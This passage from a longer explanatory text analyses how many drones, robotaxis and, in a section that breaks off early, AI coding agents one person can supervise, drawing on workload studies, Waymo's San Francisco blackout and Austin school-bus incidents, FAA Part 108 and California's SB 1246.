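*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes the job of a pilot responsible for delivery drones at Wing, a drone delivery company. Software assigns each order to a drone, which takes off, makes the delivery and flies back to its base, called a nest. The pilot doesn't decide where the drones go, whereas at Fort Campbell the swarm commander or a colleague made that decision for the robots.

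The pilot watches for hazards to the flights. One screen shows the drones and a weather report. Another shows nearby crewed aircraft, using the positions they broadcast through a system called ADS-B. The pilot pauses the system if a crewed aircraft is below a set altitude and either inside the display's inner circle or heading for it. The pilot may also pause it for high winds or low cloud.

A pause stops new departures, but drones already in the air finish their deliveries and go home. The pilot can also order drones to land immediately, though this happens very rarely. In practice, the pilot's role is mostly to halt operations across the whole fleet when necessary, and one command works as well for 80 drones as for eight.

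Police pilots have more to do for each drone. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, an article by the US drone maker Skydio about flights beyond the pilot's sight, describes a pilot who monitors an emergency call and summons a second drone when the first runs low on battery. The drones fly to the scene and back by themselves, but the pilot decides where they go, follows the live video and can take manual control. If a low-flying aircraft comes near, the pilot can make all the drones pause or descend with one click.

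### From about 30 delivery drones to 76

Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University tested whether the job at Wing gets harder as the fleet grows. Six of the company's pilots each did two one-hour sessions on its simulator, covering a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas–Fort Worth. An average of 27 or 31 drones were in the air in the first session, depending on the number of nests, and 76 in the second.

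In each hour, ten quiet minutes alternated with ten minutes that contained an event. First, one crewed aircraft came close enough to need watching, and later two did. Finally, the weather became too bad for flying, which was the only event that required a pause.

The pilots wore sensors on the chest and forearms, a microphone and an eye tracker. As with the swarm commanders, software turned the readings into a workload score out of 100, with overload starting at 60. The average score was 29 for both the smaller fleets and the larger one. The pilots' own ratings, on the same scale, were between 21 and 24 with the smaller fleets and 18 with the larger one. They also used their displays less with the larger fleet, averaging 206 clicks and other actions per session, down from 263.

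The eye-tracking data suggest why the number of drones mattered so little. Of the time pilots spent looking at the four displays, 71% went to the map of crewed aircraft and only 24% to Wing's own drones. The number of crewed aircraft over Dallas doesn't depend on how many drones Wing launches.

The researchers also used a standard modelling tool to predict the pilots' workload for fleets of these sizes. The tool normally assumes that every extra drone adds the same amount. Since people can scan a crowded display fairly efficiently, the researchers replaced this assumption with a curve that flattens as the fleet grows:

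workload = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

Here a is the workload from monitoring one drone and n is the number of drones. Going from 29 drones to 76 raises the predicted workload by 18%, compared with 162% under the original assumption. The model still predicted overload for both fleet sizes, with scores of 78 and 92, but the measured workload was about a third of that and did not rise with the larger fleet.

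Giolando, Bhagat Smith and Burgess later modeled a pilot supervising a large delivery fleet over a city. They found that the number of drones had a small effect on workload and that the visual and mental demands of the tasks explained more of the changes. This supports the Wing study's result but is hardly independent of it, since the two studies share authors and come from the same university.

All six pilots in the study by Adams and colleagues had the larger fleet in their second session, when they already knew what to expect, so practice could have hidden an increase in workload. Many of them said they had felt busier at the start because they were unsure what was coming. Adams and colleagues therefore go too far when they say their results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse.

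Six people are also too few to rule out a small effect, and the researchers did find that workload rose slightly more with the larger fleet when two crewed aircraft were nearby, mainly in the later minutes. That fleet averaged 90 drones in the first week of testing and 62 in the second, and the researchers could not find out why.

The Universities Space Research Association paid for the study, but Wing provided the pilots, the simulator and the building, and it stands to gain from evidence that one pilot can supervise more drones. The result is still informative about Wing's own system. Six pilots would probably have been enough to reveal an effect large enough to raise a score from 29 to 60.

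### Why four aircraft can be too many

Research at NASA's Langley Research Center, with the Florida Institute of Technology, seems to suggest the opposite. According to Aerospace America, Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended a presentation of the work, said the researchers had indicated firmly that "more than four aircraft would be problematic". She called this the first indication of a practical ratio.

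The evidence for this figure is somewhat indirect. The researchers flew five drones at once, but each supervisor watched only one. They used simulations to study how one person supervises several aircraft, and asked operators for feedback. The operators consistently said that they could not monitor several vehicles at once and needed more automation for the routine parts of the mission. When shown still pictures of a screen with ten vehicles, the operators worried about the amount of information.

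The NASA paper concludes that going from four vehicles to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new interface. This is a weaker claim than saying that one person can supervise at most four. Co-author Michael Politowicz told the magazine that the number depends on what the operator has to do, and that the results may not apply to every kind of drone. The work was part of NASA's research on teaming people with automation, so no drone company had a stake in it. But the magazine's account does not give the number of participants or any measurements of their performance.

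A second study from Adams's group at Oregon State did test performance with four aircraft. The university's *Drones for disaster response* describes a simulated wildfire near Sisters, Oregon, where one pilot supervises four large uncrewed aircraft that drop water or retardant. An "air boss" coordinates them over the radio. When he tells an aircraft to take off, the pilot selects it, arms it, sends the command and repeats the instruction back. The airport has no control tower, so the pilot also has to keep all four clear of other aircraft.

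All the participants were certified pilots. The researchers again combined body sensors and eye tracking with the pilots' own ratings. The pilots managed four aircraft even in complex situations, but did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the airspace at the same time from distant places. The university does not say how many pilots took part or how much worse they did. The Universities Space Research Association also funded this study.

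The Wing pilots, too, faced two crewed aircraft approaching at once, and it barely affected them. They only had to watch and decide whether to pause the fleet, whereas the pilots at the wildfire had to change the course of particular aircraft while receiving instructions over the radio.

One pilot can also supervise four aircraft easily. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center each supervise four small drones that were mapping a simulated fire. In some trials, one drone's battery drained too fast, and in others, bad weather affected all four. The pilots chose from ready-made responses, such as sending drones back to base or giving one drone's remaining route to another. They rated their workload as low, and the ratings were about the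 same whether the problem affected one drone or all four.

### The number of drones or the number of tasks

None of these four studies changed both the number of aircraft and the pilot's duties. An earlier NASA simulation study, *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), kept the duties the same and compared one, three and five aircraft modelled on the MQ-9. It analysed 15 pilots who had each flown all three numbers in 40-minute sessions. The order varied between pilots, which avoids the problem of practice in the Wing study.

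Each aircraft had to circle over a series of sites in a set pattern for a set time. The pilots also monitored camera pictures and asked air traffic control before changing course. Five times in each session, an alert warned of one or more aircraft on a conflicting path, and the pilot had to steer away.

| | One aircraft | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' workload ratings, added up | 32 | 66 | 76 |
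| Sites completed, out of 18 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Average time spent circling after a job had ended | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 211 seconds |
| Response to a single conflict, aircraft already selected | 12 seconds | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Response to a single conflict, another aircraft selected | n/a | 14 seconds | 16 seconds |

With five aircraft, workload was more than twice as high, and aircraft that had finished a job circled for minutes before the pilot sent them on. The pilots still responded quickly to most conflicts. They were slow when two aircraft had conflicts at the same time, taking about 30 seconds to move the one they had not selected, whether they were supervising three aircraft or five.

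Despite these delays, the pilots were at fault for coming too close to another aircraft only three times in the whole experiment, and only once because of a slow response. The number of aircraft therefore affected the mission much more than safety. One pilot said that five aircraft was the maximum and described it as exhausting.

These results are consistent with Wing's if some of a pilot's work, such as checking the weather, is the same for any number of drones, while the rest increases with each added drone. The fan-out formula covers only the work that increases, which the designers of delivery drones have nearly eliminated.

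Suppose a pilot spends 20 minutes of every hour watching the sky and the weather. If each delivery drone adds five seconds, 30 drones add two and a half minutes and 76 add a little over six, a difference that would be hard to measure. Four firefighting aircraft that each need eight minutes for commands, radio calls and course changes would add 32 minutes, and a fifth would fill the hour.

| Study | Pilots | Aircraft per pilot | What each aircraft needed from the pilot | Outcome |
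|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | 6 | About 30, then 76 | Almost nothing | No overall change in workload |
| Aerospace America on NASA Langley | Not given | Several in simulation, ten in pictures | Monitoring | Operators wanted more automation |
| Oregon State University | Not given | 4 | Commands, radio replies and course changes | Worse when avoiding other aircraft |
| Dulchinos and colleagues | 10 | 4 | A ready-made response to a problem | Low workload |
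| Rorie and colleagues | 15 | 1, 3 and 5 | Circling patterns, camera tasks and course changes | Higher workload and idle aircraft, but few dangerous encounters |

Differences in duties and automation explain most of the apparent conflict. A ratio means little without those details, and neither four nor 76 is a limit for drones in general.

But duties can't explain everything, because the number of drones also affects how often something goes wrong. If one flight in 1,000 needs individual help, a pilot with 76 drones will get about two and a half times as many requests as a pilot with 30, and more often two at once. The Wing study left this out, since its events affected the whole fleet and the researchers excluded the command to land immediately. Adams and colleagues plan a second phase that will vary other factors, such as the size of the area and how much its parts differ.

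To separate the two influences, researchers would have to vary them independently, for example by giving the same pilots 10, 30 and 80 drones, once with only a pause command and once with the duty to reroute individual drones. The order should differ between pilots. Some drones should fail in ways that their software does not report, as drone 4 did over the flooded valley, and some should fail together. The main measures should be how quickly the pilot acts and how close the aircraft come to each other, because a pilot can miss a warning even when the workload score is comfortable.

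### When nothing happens for a long time

About 52 minutes into each session, the weather report changed to conditions that should have made the Wing pilots pause the fleet. A question about two minutes later tested whether they had reacted, and in the first session four of the six gave a wrong answer. Three were still wrong at the next question, three and a half minutes after that. The researchers think the pilots who had not paused the system probably had not noticed the change.

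This is hard to see in the overall figures because most of the awareness questions were easy. Pilots answered 93% of them correctly in the first session. During quiet periods, a pilot asked to name the most erratic aircraft could name any aircraft on the display, and the right answer to whether the system's status would soon change was "no". Pilots got seven of the 12 questions that tested the reaction to the weather wrong, and gave only one other wrong answer in the session.

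Workload was low just before the weather changed. In the first session, the average workload score fell from 32 or 34 in the first quiet period to about 25 in the third. The software counts any score below 20 as underload, meaning the person has too little to do. With the larger fleet, the pilots' own ratings averaged below 20 for the whole hour.

Boredom is only one possible explanation. The researchers could not change the live conditions shown in Wing's usual weather tools, so they put the report on a slide as plain text and later replaced the text. The pilots were not used to this, and the first two did not know when to expect an update. In the second session, when all the pilots knew what the test involved, only one of the four who had been wrong before still answered the later question incorrectly. Wing's normal tools might have drawn attention to the change, but pilots might have missed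 it there too.

Still, the case shows how an attentive pilot can miss something important. The pilots watched the map of crewed aircraft closely but gave only 3% of their glances to the weather report. A line of text that changes without an alert is easy to miss, much like the frozen camera in the flood search.

Adding drones is unlikely to keep a pilot alert if each drone needs almost no input, because the extra symbols give the pilot more to look at but hardly anything to decide. If the automation improves, pilots will have even less to do, and the cases left to them will be the unusual ones. Dulchinos and colleagues point out that automation can fail abruptly in conditions its designers did not plan for, and that a person who has been out of the loop then struggles to understand what is happening.

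Their own remedy was an assistant that shows the risk to the mission as a number from 0 to 100, coloured green, yellow or red, and reports each change in a chat window. When the risk reaches 50, it suggests a response and selects the affected drones, and the pilot can ask why. In trials, the assistant made no significant difference to pilots' performance, workload or awareness, although there were signs that they preferred having it.

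But each trial lasted only about 15 minutes and always included a problem, so the pilots had little time to become bored. The assistant might help more after three uneventful hours. The Wing sessions were longer, but they too had an event in every other ten-minute period, so their results may be too favourable to represent a real shift on which nothing happens. A proper test would need sessions as long as a working shift, with perhaps a single event near the end. For a danger as clear as a weather report below the legal minimum, the software could more simply pause the fleet itself and let the pilot decide when to resume.

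### Police drones under a waiver

According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and flight operations, current US rules for small civil drones do not allow one person to act as remote pilot for more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants these waivers.

According to Skydio, the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department received approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee up to four of the company's X10 drones at once. The New York Power Authority followed in January 2026. The company says the FAA later created a streamlined process for public safety organisations, and that 12 more agencies received approval, including the police in New York City, San Francisco and Oklahoma City.

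These details come from an article that Skydio paid to place on a police news site. The article lists the agencies but does not reproduce the FAA's waivers, so readers cannot tell from it what conditions the FAA attached or what evidence persuaded it. Skydio says the FAA requires applicants to explain how a pilot can supervise several aircraft without reducing safety. The company offers its own software as the answer but gives no measurements of how pilots cope with four drones.

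The software takes over much of the pilot's work. The drones plan routes around buildings and terrain. When the battery is low or the connection fails, they return to their dock, or land in a designated safe zone if they can't reach it. They typically stay below 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. This reduces the main duty that caused trouble at the simulated wildfire.

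How hard it is to supervise four drones depends on what they are doing. Four drones flying pre-programmed patrols around a substation are like a small version of Wing's fleet. But when two emergency calls come in together, the pilot can't follow a suspect on one camera while searching for an injured person on another. The drones can hover safely until the pilot is free, but the people on the ground may not be able to wait. An approval for "up to four" covers both situations, so the police department has to decide when to use fewer.

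### What Part 108 would change

The FAA is preparing a rule, Part 108, that would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight without individual waivers. It published a proposal on 7 August 2025, and the final version was due by 7 December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the rule had been under review at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs since 10 July. Waivers therefore remained the way to put several drones under one pilot.

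The FAA's proposed rule would let one person supervise many highly automated drones in some cases, according to Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*. One person could do so if, for example, the system had passed a specific validation check or the operator used a designated "flight coordinator". The trade publication gives scheduled inspections of energy substations as an example. The limit would stay at one drone per supervisor under more restrictive permits, or where certified automation does not cover the risks.

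This is a trade publication's interpretation of a draft, which is a weak basis for planning how many pilots to hire. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* says the proposal has permits for lower-risk operations, including package delivery, and certificates for higher-risk ones. Permits would limit the size of a company's fleet, but a fleet limit doesn't determine how many drones each person may watch. A company with 100 drones could have one person on duty or ten.

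The final text may differ from the proposal. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its substance was not yet public when the FAA submitted it for review. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, has suggested that little will change, saying in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* that what is already public is "very much what's coming".

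If Autonomy Global's interpretation is right, the proposal makes the ratio of drones to pilots depend on the automation rather than setting one number for all drones, which is consistent with the studies. The validation check will be the difficult part. If it covered only whether the drones fly reliably, it would miss the failure in the Wing sessions, where the simulated drones did nothing wrong and the pilots overlooked a change in the weather.

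The proposal would also affect the pilot's main task of watching for crewed aircraft. ADS-B shows only aircraft that broadcast their position. According to AVweb, the proposal would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast to give way to drones in certain circumstances, with exceptions such as aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport. In those cases, a pilot supervising 76 drones would have to rely on the aircraft's crew to spot and avoid a small drone, because the aircraft wouldn't appear on the pilot's display.

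## Remote assistance for robotaxis

In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to an automated vehicle that continues to drive itself. Remote staff at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, answer requests from whichever car needs help, usually within seconds. They don't watch any particular car, whereas the pilot of a delivery fleet watches the sky for every drone.

Much of what is publicly known about remote assistance work comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) likens the people who advise Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who help human truck drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish.

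### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo car turns into a street and finds a delivery truck across its lane. The software cannot determine whether the truck is about to leave, so it sends a request, which goes to a free assistant certified for that kind of question. The assistant looks at the camera images and suggests a path around the truck. The car's software checks the path against its current sensor data, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. The assistant is then available for another request.

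In a video that Waymo cites in its letter to Markey, an assistant suggested a route, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter that route. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the assistant proposed merging again, and the car merged.

Waymo's cars sometimes proceed without waiting for an answer from a remote assistant. The company says the software sends requests even when it could confidently carry on by itself, and that it resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. Motional describes a more cautious sequence, in which the car stops, then sends a proposed plan that the remote assistant approves or replaces. This resembles level 5 of the Sheridan and Verplank scale, where the machine needs a human's approval to act, except that the car can still reject a plan the human has approved.

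A car's ability to reject remote advice protects passengers from dangerous suggestions, but it can also leave the car stuck. Attack of the Fanboy's *Waymo car gets stuck while trying to leave a parking lot* describes a rider's video from Atlanta, in which the car stopped sideways across a road partway through a three-point turn. A Waymo representative tried to get it moving, then told the rider that the car was "not taking my suggestion" and that he would bring in another specialist. The site could not verify Waymo's side of the story.

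### After a crash

Waymo gives its assistants different tasks according to their training. The simplest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean. The Event Response Team, senior staff who all work in the United States, handles collisions. They talk to the police and the rider, arrange towing and collect data for regulators.

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes what a remote assistant did after a crash. In Santa Monica, California, a student crossed quickly between queuing cars into the path of a Waymo travelling at 17 mph. The car braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. No remote assistant could have prevented the collision, because a request takes seconds to answer. Waymo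 leaves all emergency braking and swerving to the car.

The Event Response Team also has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a team member can make it move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of traffic. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. According to the company's letter, they can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, reboot its systems, unlock its doors or change its destination. They can also drive it themselves, which Tesla calls a last resort for rare cases, though it doesn't give the number of cases. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph.

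A remote assistant who takes over a Tesla, rather than answering a question, moves to the innermost of Cummings and Mitchell's nested loops and can't help any other car in the meantime. The benefit is that a car stuck across a junction doesn't have to wait for someone to drive out to it.

Delay matters more for remote driving than for remote assistance. At 10 mph, a car travels more than four feet in 300 milliseconds, so a remote driver with that much delay sees the street from where the car was four feet back. When a remote assistant suggests a path, the car itself reacts to anything that has changed in the meantime.

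### About 43 cars for each person on duty

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines.

This ratio is not a fan-out, because no assistant looks after 43 cars. Some cars are parked or charging at any moment, and the 70 assistants include the Event Response Team, which may spend a long time on a single crash.

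The number of assistants limits how much help the cars can get. With seventy people on duty at all times, assistants work 11,760 hours a week, while the fleet provides about 400,000 rides. Even if the assistants were always busy, they could spend an average of only about 106 seconds on each ride. The fleet drives about ten miles per ride, including the distance without passengers, so people can't be steering the cars for more than a small part of the way. But 106 seconds is enough for three half-minute requests on every ride, so requests could still be common.

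### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in these requests. A backlog built up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

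The city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the disruption on 2 March 2026. In its summary, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders. City officials complained that Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case.

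SFCTA also reports that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. The figure makes more sense as a number of stoppages, with some cars stopping several times, than as a number of cars. Waymo's whole fleet had only about 3,000 cars in six cities two months later, so about half of them would have had to stall in San Francisco. The published accounts don't settle the question, since neither SFCTA nor Waymo gives the number of cars in the city that day. At the hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic.

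Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it began its service. With a small fleet, an unnecessary request took an assistant a few seconds to answer. During the blackout, the requests left cars standing in traffic.

Since the blackout, Waymo has given its cars more information about power outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively, and has introduced a system for prioritizing problems. Fewer requests for remote help mean shorter queues, but the cars then have to judge more situations by themselves, including junctions where police are directing traffic, as they did during the blackout. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because of problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions, as Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*.

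Hogan also describes a Waymo that tried to drive past a police car weaving across a California freeway to hold back traffic. If the software treats the space beside the police car as an ordinary opening, it won't request help, and no remote assistant will know that anything is wrong.

### Why an average hides a surge

In a hypothetical example, a pool of 70 remote assistants has plenty of time on an ordinary day and far too little during a blackout. On the ordinary day, each of 3,000 cars needs 30 seconds of help once an hour. That adds up to 25 hours of work every hour, so on average 25 assistants are busy and 45 are free. By the fan-out formula, one assistant could handle 120 such cars, and the whole pool could handle 8,400.

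Suppose 1,500 of the cars send their requests at the same moment, though each needs no more help than in an ordinary hour. The 70 assistants need 11 minutes to answer them all, and the average car waits more than five minutes.

A real blackout lasts longer, and a car that gets past one dark signal soon reaches another. Suppose 1,000 cars are in the affected area and each drives for five minutes between requests:

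cars per assistant = (300 + 30) / 30 = 11

cars for the whole pool = 70 × 11 = 770

With 1,000 cars, the queue never clears. The assistants answer 140 requests a minute, enough to keep 700 cars moving. The other 300 are stationary at any moment, 70 of them with an assistant and 230 in the queue. Each car waits about 100 seconds every time it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added this kind of wait time to the fan-out formula, and here it occurs even though every assistant works without a pause.

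If requests arrived evenly, any one of three changes would be enough to clear the queue: adding 21 assistants, taking 230 cars off the road, or changing the software so that each car sends a request every ten minutes instead of every five. Waymo's update for power outages takes the last approach. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer taxis available, bring in more staff or move requests to another centre. Wildfire supervisors sometimes keep aircraft at base for a similar reason.

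A real pool of assistants is less flexible than the one in the example. Waymo's assistants can answer only the kinds of request they are certified for, and cars in other cities also need help during a blackout.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a vehicle with an automated driving system passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin, Texas. A shorter queue would not have prevented this. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident from video evidence.

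A school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for this. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle went past while it waited for an answer. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and there was no crash.

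The car in Austin had acted correctly until it received the remote assistant's answer. Waymo and the other companies say their cars can reject bad advice, but this safeguard works better for some kinds of advice than for others. If an assistant suggests a path, the software can check whether a cyclist is in the way. The Austin car, however, had sent its question because its software could not reliably determine whether the signals were active, so it presumably had little basis for rejecting the answer.

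The remote assistant's wrong "no" sent the empty car past a bus that children were boarding, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have kept it waiting a little longer. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm a "no", though this would double the work for those requests and lengthen the queue during a surge. The car could also stay where it is for as long as its sensors detect what might be a stop arm, even if the assistant says "no".

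Waymo judges its assistants on how accurately and quickly they handle requests. A speed target may encourage hasty answers, but there is no evidence that it did here. The NTSB has not explained why the assistant said no.

The NTSB released its preliminary report on 3 March 2026, before determining a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. By January, Waymo cars had received at least two dozen violations for passing school buses in Austin. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded that none of the incidents had led to a collision and that he was confident the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

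Waymo issued a recall over the school bus problem in December 2025, after updating the affected cars' software in November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has now opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, adds that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update. The query is not a finding against Waymo; it will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

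The incident on 12 January also came after the update. It shows that better software for recognising school buses may not be enough if a remote assistant can tell a correctly stopped car to drive on. The number of other incidents that involved a remote assistant is not public.

### Request rates and delays

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes what the seven companies told him. None disclosed how often its vehicles receive help from a person. Markey argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the vehicles really are.

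Waymo replied that the number of requests reveals little about its software, because the cars resolve most of them on their own. It said that requests per mile had fallen considerably, but that publishing exact rates would help its competitors. May Mobility objected that companies measure requests differently, so a comparison could mislead. Motional partly answered, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. That share could have fallen because other kinds of request increased, so it doesn't show whether Motional's cars need less help overall.

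May Mobility's objection is reasonable, because a car that often requests confirmation may be safer than one that rarely does. A shared definition would largely solve the problem. Companies could report how many requests a person answered per 1,000 miles, and how often the answer changed what the car did. The public would also need to know the longest waits at the busiest times to judge whether companies have enough staff.

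Markey's letter asked for the average and longest times between a car's request and a person starting to deal with it. Most of the figures he received cover only latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote assistant. Waymo said that a car gets its answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, but it didn't give the longest time.

| Company | Location of remote staff | Typical one-way latency | Longest latency |
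|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not reported |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Not reported |
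| Zoox | United States | Not reported | 333 ms |

Markey's report cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. The companies argue that latency matters much less for assistance because the car keeps driving itself and checks any advice against its current surroundings.

The companies are largely right about latency, but they leave out the longer delays. Waymo's overseas staff receive pictures a tenth of a second later than its US staff, and a car travelling at 25 mph covers less than four feet in that time. If an assistant takes five seconds to look at the scene and reply, the car covers more than 180 feet. The delay grows to minutes when requests back up, and moving the Philippine staff to Michigan would hardly reduce either the assistants' response time or the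 backlog.

Several companies said that their vehicles pull over or stop safely if they lose contact with remote staff. Markey takes this as evidence that the vehicles depend on timely human help, while the companies present it as proof that the vehicles can stay safe without it. The blackout partly supports both views. The cars seem to have avoided collisions while they waited, since SFCTA's summary mentions delays and obstructions but no crashes, though many could not get out of the way without help.

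Markey also criticises Waymo because its staff in the Philippines hold local driving licences instead of US ones. Waymo says it trains them on the road rules where its cars operate, retrains them every six months and leaves the most complex emergencies to US staff. After the school bus incident, Markey asked whether the assistant had a US licence and whether latency was to blame. Neither the licence nor latency seems likely to explain the incident, because the assistant was in Michigan and the bus had its stop arms out long enough for four other vehicles to pass before the assistant answered.

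### California's new rules

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies with driverless cars to maintain a phone line for emergency services. Each car must also have a two-way voice link so that first responders nearby can talk to a remote human operator. *SB 1246* (Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, 2026), an official analysis of a further bill, describes these requirements. The law that imposed them also lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule.

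California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued regulations for autonomous vehicles in 2026. State Senator Dave Cortese said the regulations reinforced the case for his bill, SB 1246, according to his office's *Senator Dave Cortese Responds to California DMV Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The bill became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2028.

An early version of California's *SB 1246* would have required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. Legislators later relaxed this to one for every five. A fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people on duty under the first ratio and 600 under the second, compared with Waymo's 70.

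In the invented example, 1,000 assistants would answer the 1,500 simultaneous requests in 60 seconds, and 600 would take 90 seconds. But in an ordinary hour, only 25 assistants would be busy on average. The rest would have almost nothing to do, which is also a risk, as the Wing pilots who overlooked a change in the weather show. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, published by the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, makes the related objection that a fixed ratio ignores how often the cars request help.

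The official digest of the final law, which CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces, contains no ratio. Companies must instead have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that can take place at once. This requirement addresses peak demand, which overwhelmed Waymo in the blackout. But a company could have enough bandwidth for 1,500 video links and still have only 70 people to answer them. The June version of the bill had required companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents. In the digest of the final law, the staffing requirement covers only local incident technicians, who go out to the cars.

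Companies must dispatch these technicians immediately after a crash or when emergency services request them. The DMV has until July 2028 to set guidelines for how quickly they should arrive. If a fleet-wide failure might create a traffic hazard or delay emergency services, the company must immediately tell the local authorities where its cars are and what state they are in.

Companies will also face penalties if their cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The 40-minute ambulance delay during the blackout would have exceeded that limit, but a 20-minute delay would not, even though a delay that long can be fatal.

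Remote drivers will have to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The June version of the bill defined a remote driver as someone who steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, and treated people who only give advice as remote assistants. If the final law keeps this distinction, the requirements will apply to Tesla's staff when they take over a car, but not to Waymo's staff in the Philippines. An early draft would have required remote assistants, too, to be in the United States.

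From 2028, companies will have to send the DMV quarterly data on technician response times, crashes, immobilised cars, obstructions and requests from emergency services. The DMV will publish summary statistics. The digest's list does not include routine requests from cars to remote assistants, so companies may still be able to keep secret how often cars make these requests, which Markey wanted to know.

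## Developers supervising many AI coding agents at once

A remote assistant's part in a robotaxi ride usually ends when the car drives on, but a developer who supervises coding agents also has to check what they have made. A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan a programming task, edit files, run commands and test the result. The developer starts several agents on separate tasks, and each works for minutes or hours. Meanwhile, the developer answers questions from some and inspects the finished work of others. If the work is good, the developer merges it into the code the whole team uses. Many teams first put the changes in a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can review.

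### One session with four agents

Suppose a developer maintains the control software for the drones over the flooded valley and has four tasks to hand out: an alert for frozen cameras, a map layer that shows power lines, a downloadable record of each day's flights, and tests for the code that sends a drone home when its battery is low. The developer writes instructions for four agents, gives each its own copy of the code and starts them all.

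After ten minutes, the third agent stops to ask whether to leave out flights with gaps in their position data or mark them as incomplete. The developer is reading the second agent's map code and doesn't see the question for another six minutes.

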